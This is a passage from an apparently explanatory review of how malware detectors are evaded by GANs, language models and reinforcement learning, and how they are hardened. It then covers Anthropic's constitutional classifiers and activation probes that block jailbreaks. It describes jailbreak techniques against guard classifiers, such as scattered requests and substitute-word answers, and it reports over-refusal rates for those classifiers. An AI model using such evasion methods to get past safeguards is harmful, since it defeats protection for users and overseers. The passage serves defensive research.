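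Yuan and colleagues also compared GAPGAN with a gradient search that uses the detector's weights. They tested both with 10% added bytes against MalConv and four other neural-network detectors on two datasets. The gradient search did better in six of the ten comparisons and GAPGAN in four, which is a good result for an attack that uses only the detector's labels. Once trained, GAPGAN reportedly takes 0.02 seconds per file, compared with more than two hours for the gradient search.

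### What random bytes achieve

In the same experiments, adding random bytes got more than half of the detected malware in datasets 2 and 4 past MalConv, without any learning by the attacker. At 10% added bytes on dataset 2, random bytes had a 60.21% success rate and GAPGAN had 98.21%. On dataset 4, the figures were 57.52% and 76.88%. Training the generator thus added 38 percentage points on dataset 2 and 19 on dataset 4.

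MalConv's max-pooling may explain this. The network keeps only each filter's highest response, so added bytes can raise these responses but will hardly ever lower them, as long as the original bytes stay in place. The responses to the malicious code therefore remain, and the added bytes must work by triggering filters that count towards a benign verdict, much like the features with negative weights in the toy detector. Adding more bytes makes it more likely that some of them will trigger such a filter by chance.

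Much smaller amounts of random data rarely evade detection. In *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors*, which limited added data to 10 KB, the random baseline succeeded against MalConv for only 2.79% of files. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Hrdonka and Jureček, 2026) reports a success rate of 3.87% against MalConv for Linux programs modified with mainly random data.

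The results also depend on the detector. Another design Yuan and colleagues tested missed 70.47% of the malware with random bytes when trained on dataset 2, but only 9.03% when trained on dataset 4. They trained their detectors on at most 14,000 files, while Raff and colleagues used up to two million for the original MalConv. Small training sets can't be the whole explanation, since Hrdonka and Jureček trained theirs on 882 files. A generator's success rate means little without the rate for random changes of the same size against the same detector.

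### Attacks with one query or none

MalGAN and GAPGAN both query the detector throughout their training. *Query-Free Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gibert et al., 2023) describes a GAN that trains without querying any detector. It learns to make malware's features resemble those of harmless programs. Gibert and colleagues applied it to byte counts, function calls and text found in the file.

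Gibert and colleagues report that this attack worked about as well as MalGAN and produced more realistic examples. The altered malware also reduced the performance of more advanced learned detectors, and on average fewer VirusTotal antivirus engines flagged it. The likely reason is that detectors learn from similar collections of harmless software, so malware that resembles this software can evade many of them at once. Hiding a detector's outputs from an attacker would not prevent this kind of attack.

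Language models offer another way to imitate harmless files. They learn to predict the next item in a sequence, which can be a byte as well as a word. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) describes an attack in which a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, learned from harmless programs and generated bytes to add to malware. On average, 73.24% of the modified files evaded MalConv. Adding more bytes raised the rate, but with diminishing returns.

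MalGPT, the system in *Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors*, uses GPT-2, an early transformer language model from OpenAI. MalGPT's developers trained the model on 13,554 harmless Windows system files. Given a malicious file, it generates up to 10 KB of bytes to add to that particular file. The attacker can query the detector only once, so the attempt fails if the detector flags the altered file.

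Under this rule, MalGPT got 24.51% of 6,307 malicious files past MalConv. MalRNN, an earlier recurrent network trained on harmless files, got 4.12% past. Adding parts of harmless files chosen to lower the detector's score worked for 15.86%. MalGPT had its highest rate, 28.38%, on viruses and its lowest, 18.86%, on backdoors, which let an intruder into a computer. The paper attributes the higher rate on viruses to their often small size, which makes 10 KB a larger part of the altered file. That matches GAPGAN's better results on small files.

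MalGPT's rate of one in four is low compared with GAPGAN's figures, but its task is harder because its first version has to work. An attacker who can query a detector repeatedly can discard the versions that fail.

### Genetic search and reinforcement learning

Other attacks change real files directly, so they never have to convert features back into a program. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent picks a change from a list, applies it to the file and queries the detector. The agent receives a reward when the file passes, and over many files it learns which changes tend to work. Others use a genetic search, which produces many variants of a file, keeps the most successful ones and alters them further.

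In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) tested several such tools. MAB-Malware, which uses reinforcement learning, got 90.99% of its altered files past MalConv and 74.77% past a detector made of decision trees. GAMMA, which uses a genetic search, got 36.29% past MalConv. A method that uses the detector's gradient had the highest evasion rate against MalConv, 93.05%.

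Kozák and Jureček did not include a GAN, so their figures don't show which approach is best. But MAB-Malware's rate against MalConv is within the range that GAPGAN reached with 10% added bytes, and other tools have reached higher rates against other detectors. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) cites a rate of 98.67% against the EMBER classifier for MalwareTotal, which also uses reinforcement learning, compared with 76.52% for MAB-Malware and 74.26% for GAMMA. These figures come from MalwareTotal's own developers, who had an interest in a favourable comparison. Still, a GAN is clearly not necessary for high evasion rates. The main advantage of a GAN is that, once trained, it can alter a new file almost instantly.

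Learning does not always add much to these attacks either. Košťál and Jureček report that between 10% and 24% of files from Gym-malware, which pioneered reinforcement learning for this purpose, evaded the target. An agent that picked its changes at random did only about two percentage points worse. As with GAPGAN, much of the effect came from the kinds of change available, and less from how well the attack chose among them.

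### Evasion rates in 2026

Research on Linux malware started later, and there is less of it. Hrdonka and Jureček built a simplified genetic search for Linux programs. It leaves out the usual step of combining two variants because the result is often a corrupted file. They tested it on 160 malicious files, of which MalConv initially detected 155. The search got 105 of those 155 (67.74%) past the detector.

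They then restricted the search to different groups of changes. The group they considered safest, because it leaves the file's structure untouched, still reached an evasion rate of 49.68%. Replacing parts of the program's own code with equivalent code, which they considered riskiest, never succeeded. So this detector's output hardly depended on how the malware's code was written. However, the test set was small, and the detector was trained on only 441 malicious programs. A detector trained on more malware might have relied more on the code.

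Košťál and Jureček assembled two collections of altered Windows malware, one sorted by malware family and the other by type, such as spyware. They altered the files with five existing tools in six configurations. One of the tools, Pesidious, combines a GAN with reinforcement learning. In the first collection, the EMBER classifier had detected 18,750 of the files before alteration, and 18,441 of those (98.35%) evaded it afterward. In the second, 23,239 of 25,204 (92.20%) did.

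Košťál and Jureček reached these rates by selecting, for each original file, the best of up to six altered versions, mainly by EMBER's score. No single tool achieved them. Three of the six set-ups had also targeted EMBER. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who can try several tools and see the detector's score for every result. One of the tools, GAMMA, enlarged the files in the second collection by more than 1,000% on average, which would make them less plausible.

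The target was also an old detector, trained on data from 2018. It flagged only 42.1% of the first collection before anyone altered the files, while the newer detector that Joyce and colleagues released with EMBER2024 flagged 97.6% of the same originals. Košťál and Jureček also tested some of the tools against this newer detector and had relatively little success. They conclude that none of the tools could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. Leading antivirus products also mostly resisted the altered files. Near-total evasion of the 2018 classifier is therefore a poor guide to how well current detectors resist evasion.

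### Whether the altered files still worked

An evasion rate counts every file that a detector passes, including files that no longer work. Ling and colleagues consider it almost impossible to prove that an altered program still works as before. They suggest running it and the original in the same isolated environment and comparing what they do. They write that for most attacks, the claim that behaviour is preserved rests on only limited checks.

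| Study | Altered objects | Check that they still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tan | Feature lists | None possible, as they built no files |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Android apps | Installed and started the apps on an emulator |
| Yuan and colleagues | Windows files | Argued from the kind of change, with no reported test |
| MalGPT | Windows files | Used VirusTotal, without describing the check |
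| Hrdonka and Jureček | Linux files | Designed the changes to be safe, with no reported execution test |
| Košťál and Jureček | Windows files | Left the check out as beyond their scope |

Even Pierazzi and colleagues use only a basic test, which they describe as a smoke test. It shows that an app starts but can't cover everything the app might do. Their stronger argument is that the added code never runs. Yuan and colleagues reason similarly that adding bytes a program never uses should leave its behaviour unchanged. This reasoning is convincing in principle, but it assumes that the software making the changes works correctly.

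Košťál and Jureček found that Pesidious returned the same file for several different inputs, 332 times in the first collection and 2,143 times in the second. One file can't do what several different malicious programs do. In other cases the tool returned the input unchanged. They noticed these errors only when they validated the final dataset. They replaced the faulty files but did not run the remaining ones to check that they worked.

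Requiring that files still run may also lower the evasion rate. AMG, a reinforcement-learning tool, can make only changes that its developers carefully tested for safety. Košťál and Jureček cite an evasion rate of 53.84% for AMG against the EMBER classifier, far below MalwareTotal's 98.67%. The two tools differ in other ways, so this restriction may not explain the whole gap.

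## Retraining malware detectors on generated samples

When malware evades a detector, the antivirus company can collect the files, label them as malware and retrain the detector on them. Hu and Tan tested this response against MalGAN, whose generator adds features to malware until a detector classifies it as benign. After they retrained a random forest detector on MalGAN's output, it detected 100% of the altered malware, including altered versions of test programs it had not seen.

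Hu and Tan then retrained the generator against the new forest. Within one epoch (one pass through the training data), the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. They alternated between retraining the detector and the generator ten times, with the same result each time.

Each new round also took the attacker far less training than the original attack, which took about 40 epochs. Hu and Tan add that an antivirus company needs a long time to collect and label enough samples, while the attacker can respond as soon as the company releases an update. They conclude that learned malware detectors "can hardly work in this case".

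### What the ten rounds depend on

The forest always received the same 160 features, and the attacker knew all of them. Retraining changed how the forest used these features but gave it no new information about a program. A real antivirus company could add features, such as the program's behaviour in an isolated environment, and the attacker would then have to find out what had changed.

The generator could also add any number of features. If a program uses 60 of the 160 functions, the generator can add any combination of the other 100, which gives 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists. Tens of thousands of training samples cover almost none of them. The forest may have reached 100% by learning a pattern common to the current generator's lists, in which case the next generator only had to avoid that pattern. Hu and Tan did not examine what the forest had learned.

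The attacker had unlimited free queries, while the forest learned only from samples that an earlier generator had already produced. Hu and Tan do not say whether retraining included the samples from previous rounds. If it didn't, the generator could have gone back to an old pattern. They also do not report whether the retrained forests still recognised harmless software.

The add-only rule limits the attacker too, which a defender can use. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built MalSets, an Android malware detector whose score can never fall when an app gains features. Earlier detectors with this property detected less malware because they could not count any feature as evidence that a program was harmless. Herzog and colleagues cite a drop of about 13% in one such detector's detection rate.

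Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on apps from a 30-month period with regular retraining, including a setting in which altered malware entered the retraining data. None of five families of add-only attack evaded it, even when the attacker knew its design and weights. A detector can therefore withstand added features, although retraining a random forest on batches of old samples did not produce one in MalGAN's ten rounds. MalSets' guarantee against added features does not extend to attackers who remove or disguise features, and the tests did not include such attacks.

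### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also uses altered malware with correct labels, but it generates new examples throughout training, always against the detector's current weights. Lucas and colleagues write its goal as

min_θ Σ [ λ · max_{x′ ∈ P(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f_θ(x), y) ],

where θ stands for the detector's weights and the sum runs over training files x with correct labels y. P(x) is again the set of permitted variants of x, and the loss L is large when the score f_θ is far from the correct label. The inner maximum picks the variant that the detector classifies worst. The number λ, often 0.5, sets how much that variant counts relative to the original file.

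Suppose the detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.95 and the file's worst variant a score of 0.1. With a logarithmic loss, the original's loss is −log(0.95), or about 0.05, and the variant's is −log(0.1), or about 2.3. With λ = 0.5, the total is about 1.2, nearly all of it from the variant. Training on the original alone would barely change the detector, because the loss on that file is already close to zero.

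After each change to the weights, adversarial training searches again for variants that evade the detector. If the detector starts to rely on a pattern in one batch of attacks, the next batch can avoid that pattern and expose the mistake during training. Retraining on a fixed batch lacks this feedback. Hu and Tan tested their random forest against a new generator ten times, whereas Lucas and colleagues trained their detectors on up to 55,000 batches, each with new attacks.

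Nobody can search all of P(x) for a real program, so an attack may miss variants worse than the one it finds. The resulting detector is therefore limited by which changes the attack considers and how well it searches among them. Even so, adversarial training has a better record on malware than its alternatives. Podschwadt and Takabi compared four defences and found that all except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

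### Random changes and real attacks

Lucas and colleagues adversarially trained MalConv, the raw-byte detector, using three attacks on Windows files. Displacement moves pieces of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. In-place randomization replaces instructions with equivalent ones. The Kreuk attack adds bytes that never run.

They then ran new attacks on each trained detector, using 100 malicious files it had not seen in training. The attacker knew all the detector's weights and could make up to 200 passes through each file. An attack succeeded if it lowered the file's score below the threshold at which that detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files.

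| Attack | Success against the original detector | After training on random changes | After training on the real attack (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 78% | 5% |
| In-place randomization | 26% | 26% | 6% |
| Kreuk | 84% | 79% | 30% |

The random versions made the same kinds of changes as the attacks but didn't use the detector's gradient to choose them. Training on the random versions helped little or not at all. They also saved little time, because the guided versions of the displacement and Kreuk attacks took at most 20% longer to produce.

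The training attacks could be weaker than those in the final test and still help. Training on displacement attacks that made one pass through each file reduced the success rate of the 200-pass attack from 90% to 30%, and training on ten-pass attacks reduced it to 9%. Training on small additions to a file also gave some protection against additions three to five times as large.

Training for this robustness reduced detection of unaltered malware. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the original MalConv detected 96.1% of unaltered malware. It detected about 95% after a full epoch of training on displacement or in-place randomization, and 90.1% after training on the Kreuk attack. When Lucas and colleagues included larger Kreuk additions in training, detection fell to 17%. The Kreuk attack then succeeded more often than before, because keeping the false positive rate at 0.1% required a threshold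 that altered malware could more easily score below.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

Training on samples from one attack only partly protected against other attacks. Training on displacement samples reduced the average success rate of in-place randomization from 26% to 15%, but the Kreuk attack still succeeded 65% of the time. Training on in-place randomization samples gave little protection against displacement or the Kreuk attack.

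Training on all three attacks together gave broader protection, with attack success rates of 14% for displacement, 13% for in-place randomization and 21% for Kreuk. The detection rate for unaltered malware fell to 91.2%. Lucas and colleagues also tested this detector on changes it had not trained on, such as renaming or adding sections of a file. It classified 49% of the altered malware correctly, compared with 23% for the original detector. Some of the changes occasionally broke the files, which makes those changes less useful to a real attacker.

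### Computing costs

Lucas and colleagues could train on these attacks only after making them much faster. At the speed of earlier work, producing the in-place randomization attacks for one epoch would have taken about 31 years on a single worker. They shortened the attacks, improved the code and ran more than 140 workers on 13 servers, which reduced the time per epoch to between one and ten days.

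Software keeps changing, so detectors need regular retraining. In Herzog and colleagues' Android data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period did not appear in the training year. A defence that takes months of computing has to be repeated with each major update.

A follow-up study, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), estimated that the earlier method took 12 to 463 days of processor time per detector. Training on all three attacks took about 174 days. Testing a detector's robustness added another 1 to 35 days.

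The new method, GreedyBlock, changes influential bytes without checking that the file still runs, which avoids most of the slow program analysis. It used 91% less computing time on average and produced detectors that were more robust and better at classifying unaltered files. The strongest attack's success rate fell from as high as 100% to below 20%, while the detection rate stayed above 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

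### AutoRobust

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a type of model used as one component of a widely known commercial antivirus product. The model's input is a report of what a program did in an isolated environment, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the system functions it used. The researchers trained two versions on 26,200 programs, one to separate malware from harmless software and one to identify the malware family.

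The AutoRobust method trains a reinforcement-learning agent to alter these reports. The agent can make only changes that a malware author could make to a compiled program without breaking it. It can add entries of any kind and replace most existing ones, such as file names, but it cannot remove entries or replace system functions. After each round of attacks, AutoRobust adds the altered reports to a pool and trains the detector on both the pool and the original data. This cycle runs 15 times.

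For the final test, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch and ran it on programs they had held back. An agent that had trained against the model throughout might keep repeating the same kinds of attack, so its failure would be weak evidence that the model was robust. They also tested models that had trained on gradient-based changes, which need not correspond to anything a real program could do. The table gives attack success rates with up to 1,000 and 2,000 changes per report. Both limits are generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries.

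| Model | No adversarial training | Gradient-based changes | AutoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | 73.8% / 80.2% | 72.2% / 71.8% | 0.0% / 1.6% |
| Malware family | 100% / 99.8% | 99.5% / 99.8% | 0.0% / 0.5% |

The drop from about 100% to about 0% therefore applies to the model that identifies families, not to the malware detector, which started at 74–80%. Both models stayed about 99% accurate on unaltered reports.

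AutoRobust also apparently taught the models to rely more on entries that an attacker could not easily alter. The malware detector at first relied heavily on files, whose names an attacker can easily change, but relied on them less afterwards. In the family model, the most important entries became system functions, the only entries the agent could not replace.

The near-zero rates apply to this attacker and this data. The malware came from only three families, and the programs ran without a network connection, which may have hidden some of their behaviour. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues altered the reports directly and checked by hand on a few programs that the changes were possible. Rebuilding and running a program for every change would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for their method.

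They also prove that a model resists a given set of changes with probability p exactly when the best possible agent evades it with probability 1 − p. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Nobody knows whether the trained agent was the best possible one, so a different agent with the same permitted changes might find evasions that it missed.

### GAPGAN against defended detectors

Yuan and colleagues tested GAPGAN, which generates bytes to add to a malicious file, against MalConv and four other detectors after adversarial training. They trained substitute models to imitate the detectors, used these models to make adversarial examples, and retrained the detectors on those examples. With 10% added bytes, GAPGAN's success rates were between 51% and nearly 100% before retraining and between 9.49% and 57.04% afterward. The highest rate after retraining was against MalConv.

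After adversarial training, 13% to 24% of files with random bytes still got past MalConv, but almost none got past the four other detectors. Another defence, which blanks out a random 10% of the input before classification, worked less well against GAPGAN, whose success rates still ranged from 24% to 92%.

Yuan and colleagues tested the retrained detectors on files generated against the original ones. They did not retrain GAPGAN's generator, because they assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Hu and Tan's retrained forest detected every old sample but none of the new ones, so testing on old samples can make a defence look much stronger than it is. An attacker who retrained GAPGAN would probably achieve evasion rates above 9–57%.

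### Why the results differ

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Hu and Tan, Lucas and colleagues, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues all trained or ran new attacks on the retrained detector, so all three tested adaptive attacks. Adaptiveness therefore cannot explain why MalGAN succeeded again while the other attacks mostly failed. The use of adaptive attacks in these studies does make Yuan and colleagues' figures hard to compare with theirs.

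MalGAN's samples were not too weak to be useful for training either, since almost all of them had evaded the forest. The other studies suggest that the direction of the training attack matters more than how much computation it uses. Lucas and colleagues got most of the benefit from short attacks, as long as the detector's gradient guided them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoMA*, also had success with an attack that takes only a single gradient step. Their model, which attributes malware to hacker groups, stayed over 80% accurate under a stronger attack that reduced an undefended model's accuracy to below 2%.

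More effort spent training on the wrong kind of sample, by contrast, can achieve nothing. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that training a malware detector on altered feature lists gave no noticeable protection against an attack on real files, even with four times the budget. The feature-list attacks changed either a few features or almost all of them. The attack on real files could produce malware that resembled ordinary files, and the detector had not trained on anything similar.

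AutoRobust gives the clearest evidence that training has to cover the changes an attacker can actually make. With the same detector and the same type of test attacker, gradient-based training left attack success at about 72%, while training on feasible changes reduced it to 0–1.6%. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that adversarial training should use all feasible changes and only those.

GreedyBlock produced more robust detectors by training on files that do not run, so training examples do not always have to be realistic. Unrealistic ones can evidently help if they affect the detector in much the same way as real attacks.

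Training on a realistic attack is not always enough either. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examined detectors that adapt to new software every month. Training them on an attack that alters real program files made them only slightly more robust and much worse at ordinary detection. However, the undefended detector already resisted that attack surprisingly well, so there was less to gain.

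Hu and Tan's random forest trained on the right kind of change, but it probably failed mainly because each batch came from a single generator and covered only a tiny part of what the attacker could do. AutoRobust also alternated between attack and retraining, for 15 rounds, so the alternation itself is not the problem. However, AutoRobust kept the earlier attacks in its training data, which Hu and Tan do not report doing.

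The detectors' inputs may also have contributed. With only 160 yes-or-no features, altered malware could match a harmless program on almost every feature, and a detector that flagged the malware would flag the harmless program too. A behaviour report has far more detail, some of which the attacker cannot change. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each factor mattered. MalGAN's ten rounds are strong evidence against retraining on one narrow batch at a time, but much weaker evidence against adversarial training.

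### Generated malware with the wrong labels

All these defences depend on the altered malware being labelled correctly. A company that collects files from the internet cannot be sure the labels are correct, because they often come from other detectors. If an altered file evades those detectors too, it enters the training data labelled as benign, and the new detector learns to classify similar files as benign. Corrupting a classifier through its training data is called poisoning.

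Košťál and Jureček simulated this with their two collections of altered Windows malware. They trained detectors on EMBER features, varying the share of altered malware in the training data from 0.1% to 20% and the proportion of it that was mislabeled from none to all. They then measured how many other altered files from the same collection each detector missed.

In the collection sorted by malware family, a detector trained without altered files missed 26.1% of the altered files in testing. When altered files labelled as benign made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.996 in both cases, so ordinary testing on unaltered files would not have revealed the problem.

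Retraining on correctly labeled altered files generally made the detector miss fewer of them. This benefit mostly persisted when 10% of the added files had the wrong label, but at 20% or more, the detector missed more altered files than it had before retraining. An exception was the collection sorted by malware type, where the original detector missed 72.9% of the altered files. Retraining on that collection still helped with 20% of the labels wrong, and in some cases with 30%.

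The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% is a worst case, since every added file had the wrong label. Košťál and Jureček also consider the first collection unusually uniform, and the detector trained on it had overfitted. That detector found only 27.5% of the unaltered malware from the other collection. Some of the added files were faulty duplicates from one of the generators, although Košťál and Jureček expect these had little effect.

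Waiting before labelling a file would probably reduce such errors. Antivirus products missed Joyce and colleagues' 6,315 malicious files on the first scan and flagged them only later, so a company that trained on the first scan would have labelled them benign. But waiting also leaves the detector vulnerable for longer, and Hu and Tan's attacker needed only one epoch to respond to an update.

Attackers can also poison a detector with harmless programs altered to look malicious. Kozák and Jureček found that these programs reduced a detector's performance more than altered malware did. They can also increase false alarms, so to retrain safely, a company has to check the labels of harmless files that look suspicious as well as those of malware.

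## How classifiers that guard AI systems are built

An antivirus company can train its detector on millions of real malicious files. A company that guards an AI model has fewer labelled examples, and the fewest for the kinds of misuse it most wants to catch. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to have a language model write the training conversations. The developer tells the model whether to write a harmful or a harmless example, so each conversation already has a label. How well the classifier works then depends on how closely the generated conversations match those of real users.

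*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one such system from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers built safety classifiers to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a harmful domain.

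### From written rules to training conversations

The system starts with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

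A language model then writes requests that span the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which is not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It still refused sometimes, so they had another model filter out the refusals, which would have degraded the training data.

The next step is augmentation, which changes the form of an example but keeps its meaning and label. The developers translate and paraphrase the generated text, vary the standing instructions that come before a conversation, recast requests in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. More kinds of augmentation, more training data, and larger classifiers each generally improved robustness.

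Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. This helped the prototype, but they left such data out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories. They advise developers to check that each generated attack works on an unprotected model, since training on poor attacks may make a classifier worse.

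The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. Some came from contractors, and none came from real users' conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples generated from the permitted side of the constitution to the contractors' examples improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions gives many of them high scores, which forces the operator to raise the threshold.

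### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned for this one task. The input classifier reads the user's request and completes a sentence stating whether the conversation is harmful. It also learns to block requests that try to set up a code or cipher with the model.

Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier scores the text so far after every token (a word or part of a word). If a score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer there. During training, the classifier learns to predict the label of the complete answer from the part written so far.

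The system cannot take back a decision to stop, so its behavior in use depends on the highest harm score so far. Training directly on that maximum can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore began by training on every token's score and gradually shifted to the maximum. Whereas MalConv's max-pooling works on each filter separately, this method takes the maximum of the harm score itself, so later output cannot lower it.

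A classifier of this kind might detect a harmful answer only after the user has read the important part. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks. In 1.17% of the attempts, the system stopped the answer only after letting harmful information through.

### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

To choose thresholds, Sharma and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and OR-Bench, a set of requests for measuring unnecessary refusals. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer WildChat conversations.

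The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for practical use. The later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounted to 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant.

Those refusals affect some users more than others. The later version had a false positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, probably in part because small models are not good enough at advanced chemistry to identify what is dangerous.

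### Reading the question and the answer together

Separate input and output classifiers are vulnerable because neither reads the request and the answer together. An attacker can scatter a request across harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in substitute words that make sense only to someone who has seen the request. The answer then looks harmless to the output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which first reads the request and then follows the answer in that context.

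Replacing the earlier pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier needed no new kind of training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on complete exchanges. Attackers hired to test the system found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query as before. But the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers too.

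Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to reduce the compute needed. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The small one can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only leads to a second check.

In their first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so reducing its compute offered the largest further saving.

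### Linear probes

The guarded model already does much of the work that a first-stage classifier would repeat. As it processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers as its features:

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b).

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, much like the toy malware detector with four features. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum, or logit, into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

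Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on activations from all layers because probes on fewer layers did worse. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe's logit can jump on a single token, for example on an alarming word in a harmless sentence. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over the last M tokens:

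z̄_t = (1/M) · Σ_{k=0}^{M−1} (Wᵀψ_{t−k} + b).

They found that averaging logits over M = 16 tokens worked best. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of +5. Without smoothing, the high token would give a probability of 99%. The average logit is −2.5, which gives about 8%. If all 16 tokens had a logit of +1, the average would give 73%, so steady, moderate evidence counts for more than one spike. In deployment, they used a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

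Another difficulty is that the labels apply to complete exchanges. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would raise the probe's harm scores for such openings. Cunningham and colleagues gave each token a weight in the loss that grows exponentially with its smoothed logit. This weighting reduces the effect of harmless openings on training and heavily penalizes confident false alarms in harmless exchanges.

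The resulting probe, trained on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, detected recorded attacks nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of the two logits, 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

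### Cost and refusal figures

The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' figures for their own version of the 2025 system and its three successors.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

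The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Part of this saving came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, which had already reduced computation threefold, rather than from cascades or probes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

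Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 system to 0.05%, but these two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% is an increase over the guarded model's own refusals in a small sample, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The new system, which also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic. That is about a third less than the 0.073% in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. These comparisons are also rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models.

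A refusal rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If ten of those exchanges were real attempts to get help with weapons, and the system caught all ten, 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. Safety classifiers therefore need very low false positive rates, as malware detectors do. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

### Predicting how well a probe will work

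A probe depends on one model's activations, so developers have to train a new probe for each model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested whether developers can predict a probe's performance in advance. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. Their six datasets covered tasks such as recognising harmful requests, jailbreaks and false statements.

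They measured error as E = 1 − AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing has an error of 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error levelled off at a floor that depended on the number of parameters in the model, N, in billions:

E(N) = A · N^(−α).

For false statements and the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size lowered the floor by about 14%. With D labels, the error is

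E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

where B was 3,400. For a model with seven billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with a million. The last figure is practically the floor, so further labels would not help, whereas a larger model would.

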